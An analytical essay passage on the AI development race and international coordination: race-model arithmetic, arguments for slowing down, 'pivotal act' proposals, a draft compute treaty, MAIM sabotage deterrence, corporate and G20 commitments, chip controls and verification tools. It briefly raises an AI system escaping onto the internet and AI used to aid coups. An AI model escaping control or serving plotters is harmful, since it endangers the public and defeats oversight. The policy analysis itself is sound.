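- *s* is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
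- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

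Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. Suppose both start with a safety level of 0.8, and one considers cutting it to 0.79. That would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, and a win is worth about 0.8, so it would gain 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which costs it 0.005. It therefore makes the cut, and so does its rival. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the cost are equal. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities settle on

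**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

or on complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. In this example the chance of disaster is 50%. Had both teams taken full precautions, each would still have won half the time, with no disaster at all, and their expected payoffs would have been 0.5 instead of 0.25. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

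The teams' knowledge of one another also matters. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to give the chance of disaster when skill matters more (*μ* = 2):

| Teams know the capability of | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only themselves | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

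The race is more dangerous when every team knows who is ahead. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, the team in second place would drop all its precautions if that were enough to win, so a leader who is ahead by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 without risking defeat. A close race is therefore very dangerous, and teams who don't know that the race is close have less reason to reduce their precautions.

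Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. When teams know only their own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model is very simple, with one race, one winner, and teams that all agree about how dangerous the AI is. Real developers disagree, and the most optimistic of them is likely to go first, which adds a unilateralist's curse. They also publish test scores and release products, so the real race probably looks most like the bottom row of the table.

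Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams. They admit that keeping capabilities secret could make this harder. Parties to an agreement need to know whether their rivals are taking precautions, but not how close those rivals are to winning, so an inspection that revealed only the precautions would avoid much of the problem.

### Was slowing down dismissed too quickly?

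For years, many people who feared advanced AI hoped to make it safe but hardly considered trying to delay it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, found this odd because the same people thought they might design a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet considered it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people.

Her main target is the assumption that AI developers are in an arms race that nobody can leave. In one of her examples, two players each have 10 units of wealth. Building AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything:

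| | Other holds back | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so this is an assurance game. A player should hold back if it is at least 80% sure that the other will too.

The result depends heavily on the size of the danger. With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. Grace reports that the typical AI researcher in surveys puts the chance of human extinction at 5–10%, which would make this an ordinary arms race. But her example treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, the assurance game begins at a risk of about 8%. Two governments that agree on the danger could therefore still disagree about whether to race, because one minds losing more than the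 other.

Grace also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half the benefit of one side's safety work carries over to the other. The best strategy is still to put all effort into safety, even though these conditions seem to favor racing, because making the likely winner safer helps more than improving one's own chance of winning. She doesn't think her models are very good, only better than the intuitions that support racing.

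She argues from history that people quite often hold back from valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries with no treaty between them have mostly avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of babies. Restraint can spread through stigma, local laws or better information, without a central authority. She adds that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

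The usual reply is that somebody will defect. Campaigns for caution mostly influence people who are already careful, so the reckless might take the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would be a poor trigger for a pause because militaries want those abilities. Some critics also fear that chips would keep improving during a pause, so progress would jump when it ended.

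Grace's examples show that restraint is not bizarre, but most of them involve technologies, such as a strep vaccine, that offered little advantage over a rival state. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and the great powers agreed to limit them only after building thousands of bombs. Her argument is much stronger if decision-makers come to believe that superintelligence, like a mirror bacterium, would endanger whoever builds it than if they think they can control it.

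### One developer stopping the rest

Some people concluded that agreement was hopeless and proposed what they call a **pivotal act**, a single step drastic enough to change humanity's course. In the usual version, the first team with safe and very powerful AI uses it to shut down every other project. The team might hack into rivals' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, or threaten the rivals until they stop.

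Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, objects that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other organizations will not trust a team that intends to attack them, and as the team grows, its members will start to distrust one another. Rivals who fear for their property or their safety will take more risks to win. If the team gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop it.

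The race model supports the point about rivals. A company that expects the winner to destroy its equipment has more to lose from coming second, which amounts to greater enmity (*e*). When *μ* = 1 and two teams know nothing about capabilities, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

Critch accepts that the world may need a way to disable AI hardware in an emergency, for example if a system escapes onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to prepare it. Long before a company could stop its rivals by force, it would have surprising new abilities that it could show to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that many people and institutions could together bring about the change that others expect from a single act.

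A commenter on the first essay replied that telling the United Nations to do something is not a plan if nobody can persuade it to. The main disagreement seems to be about whether regulation is feasible. People who favor a pivotal act mostly agree that it would be dangerous and unlikely to work, but they think regulation is even less likely to work. Since then governments have become much more interested in AI, as Critch hoped, but they are still a long way from enforceable rules. A pivotal act also depends on the winner having made its own AI safe, and racing makes that less likely.

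### A treaty or the threat of sabotage

Two detailed proposals in 2025 were for governments to help stop the race. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, drafted a treaty. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

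The treaty would prohibit developers from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train.

Governments could enforce such limits because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors would track new chips, find existing ones and check what their owners use them for. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

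The draft also bans some research, probably its most controversial feature. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but see no alternative, because better methods have been cutting the calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match what a run at the legal maximum achieves today. Eventually inspectors would have to worry about home computers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could make such advances, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

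Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a treaty like this to fail unless it is backed by force. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose **mutual assured AI malfunction** (MAIM), in which each great power is ready to sabotage any rival project that aims for superintelligence. A state would start with spying, then move to secret tampering, open cyberattacks, and finally missile strikes on data centers. The threat of sabotage would deter states from starting such projects. They think the great powers are already more or less in this situation, because data centers are easy to attack.

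| | MIRI's treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What must states agree on?** | Detailed limits on training, chips and research | Very little at first, though shared rules would make it safer |
| **How do they detect cheating?** | Inspections, chip tracking and spying | Mostly spying, with inspections if rivals allow them |
| **What happens to a cheat?** | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Sabotage, then possibly missiles |
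| **What if a project stays hidden?** | Somebody may build superintelligence in secret | The same |

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to be destroyed, but one that tries to build superintelligence may lose only a data center. If each attempt has a 20% chance of escaping sabotage, a country that makes five attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. To deter it, its rivals would have to threaten something much worse than sabotage, which would greatly increase the danger of war.

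It is also hard to know when to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a data center that trains a dangerous model may look just like one that runs a shopping assistant. A government may wait too long for proof or start a conflict over a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree in advance on what each kind of attack means, build large data centers far from cities, and let inspectors confirm that ordinary AI services are harmless.

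Better computer security could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to guard their models against theft to keep them from terrorists. Security that keeps out terrorists will also keep out some of a rival state's saboteurs, leaving the rival with fewer options short of missiles. Missile defenses caused a similar problem in the Cold War.

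A treaty would be better if states could agree on one, because everyone would know in advance what is forbidden and could settle doubts without an attack. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest building up to a treaty in stages. The case for a treaty also has gaps. Their draft builds on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that the book makes a much fuller case for the danger than for a treaty as the best remedy or for the need for governments to adopt one now.

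Scher and colleagues' strongest argument is about timing. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Every year of delay also puts more chips in more places. But a decades-long halt would give up a great deal of medical and scientific progress, and the draft gives two governments unusual power over everybody else's research. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

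### What coordination has achieved

By December 2026, coordination had produced many promises but few limits. The first promises came from companies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy of pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

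The promises have since become more conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. A reasonable actor that would accept restraint if others did too might well say this. But if every company waits for the others, the least careful company sets the standard for all, as in a weakest-link problem. The policies still have some value, because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised.

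Governments have moved in a similar direction. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next full summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. By then, the organizers had renamed the event from the "AI Safety Summit" to the "AI Action Summit".

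Britain is now trying again. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an honest broker for a global deal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

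- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Companies could start on the second and third parts at once, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee the result described in the first. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

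The proposal does not limit how powerful a model anyone may build, and the G20 cannot punish a member that ignores what it agreed. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, though Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes pressure from Parliament for stronger rules at home. Putting agreement first makes sense if British rules alone would achieve little, but it leaves British companies without binding rules while the talks go on. A common system for reporting incidents would still be worth having, because a later treaty would need one.

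The most effective measure is unilateral. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though Chinese companies have partly got around the restrictions by renting computing power in other countries.

Chip controls slow a rival down whether or not the rival is reasonable. In the race model, they can help by giving the leader a bigger lead, which lets it take more precautions. But they may also increase enmity (*e*). If the leader's advantage doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while *e* doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and a treaty would be harder to verify if chips came from more places. So the controls probably give the United States some time but make a later agreement more difficult, and they help only if the United States uses that time for safety instead of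 speed.

### How much time a pact among the leaders would buy

Only a few companies make the most capable models, so an agreement among them looks much easier than a global treaty. But others are close behind. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the leaders by about three months.

Suppose a truly dangerous system is 12 months of progress away from today's best models, and the leading developers all agree to stop. If the developers behind them keep up their current pace, they will reach that system in 15 months, so the pact delays it by three months.

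This is probably too pessimistic, because followers copy the leaders' published ideas, and some train their models on the answers of better models. If the followers slowed to half their pace once they had nobody to copy, they would need 30 months, and the pact would have gained 18 months. Chip controls could have a similar effect. The leaders may also have better models that they haven't released, in which case the followers are further behind than they seem.

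Investors and engineers who wanted faster progress could move to trailing AI developers as soon as the leading ones stopped. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought a pact between the United States and China would last longer, perhaps a couple of years, before a developer somewhere else caught up.

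A pause agreed only among the leading companies therefore looks too short to solve a hard research problem, though it might be long enough for something more modest, such as letting outside experts test each new model before release. A longer pause would have to include the companies that make open-weight models. These companies are also few, and some of the most capable are Chinese. That is another reason an agreement between the American and Chinese governments matters more than one among American firms.

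### Tools for making agreements easier

Better technology might help with the parts of an agreement that usually fail, starting with verification. Counting chips is easier than judging intentions, and engineers may be able to build chips that show whether they are being used to train a new model or only to run an existing one. Such chips aren't yet reliable enough, so Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors physical access, much as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants.

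Companies and armies will not want foreign inspectors to read their code, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending in an AI instead. It would examine the code and the commands on site and report only whether the facility was building something forbidden. A human inspector can't promise to forget what he has seen. An inspection like this would also suit the race model, because rivals would learn whether the others were keeping the rules but not who was ahead. But both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and if they could already do that, much of the original problem would be solved. A simple and limited program would be easier to trust than a very capable one.

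AI could also act as a mediator. Suppose one government would accept a pause of up to 12 months and another insists on at least 6. In ordinary talks, the first might claim its limit was 4 months and the second might demand 15, so they would reach no deal. If each told a mediator its true limit in confidence, the mediator could propose 9 months without revealing either limit. But each government could still gain by misstating its limit. If the first said 7 and the second said 10, they would again miss the deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no bargaining procedure can always find every worthwhile deal between a buyer and a seller who keep their valuations private. AI mediators could still make talks faster and catch misunderstandings, which would help if time were short.

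Governments and companies could also commit themselves before a crisis, and the race model gives a reason to do this early. With two teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, teams that don't know who is ahead choose complete safety, while teams that do know face a 42% chance of disaster. If teams could bind themselves before they learned who was ahead, they would avoid that risk. Real developers have a good idea of who leads today but know much less about who will lead in three years.

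To work, such a commitment would need a trigger that nobody could dispute under pressure. The size of a training run is a better trigger than a judgment that a model has become dangerous, though a fixed size would allow increasingly capable models as methods improve. The commitment would also need to take effect only once enough others had signed, as the Montreal Protocol did, so that signing early would not put anyone at a disadvantage. Even then, whoever was ahead would be tempted to leave, and the others would need some way to penalize leaving.

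### Cartels and coups

As Buterin warned, anything that helps people cooperate will also help those who cooperate against everybody else. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models, they might be protecting the public, or they might be saving money and keeping prices high. Competition law normally forbids agreements to sell less of something. Cartels tend to break down because each member can secretly undercut the others. A reliable way for AI companies to monitor one another's computing would remove that weakness. The companies could reduce suspicion of collusion by limiting their agreement to safety and asking competition authorities to approve it in advance.

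Coups are a more serious danger. People who want to seize power also face an assurance game, because each will join only if enough others do, and anyone who asks too openly may be arrested. A discreet mediator that revealed a plan only when enough people were willing to join would be very useful to them.

Plotters also need many people to obey them. Bostrom notes that the hardliners who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. AI systems that carried out any order from their owner would not refuse in this way.

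One safeguard is to require openness. Governments and companies that agree to limit dangerous AI can publish the terms, members and inspection results of their agreement, as long as they leave out technical secrets. A cartel or group of plotters can't publish its plans without ruining them. Developers could build mediation tools that keep each party's bargaining position private but make any final agreement public. That would not stop people from building secret versions, which is a good reason to be careful about who gets the most capable systems first.
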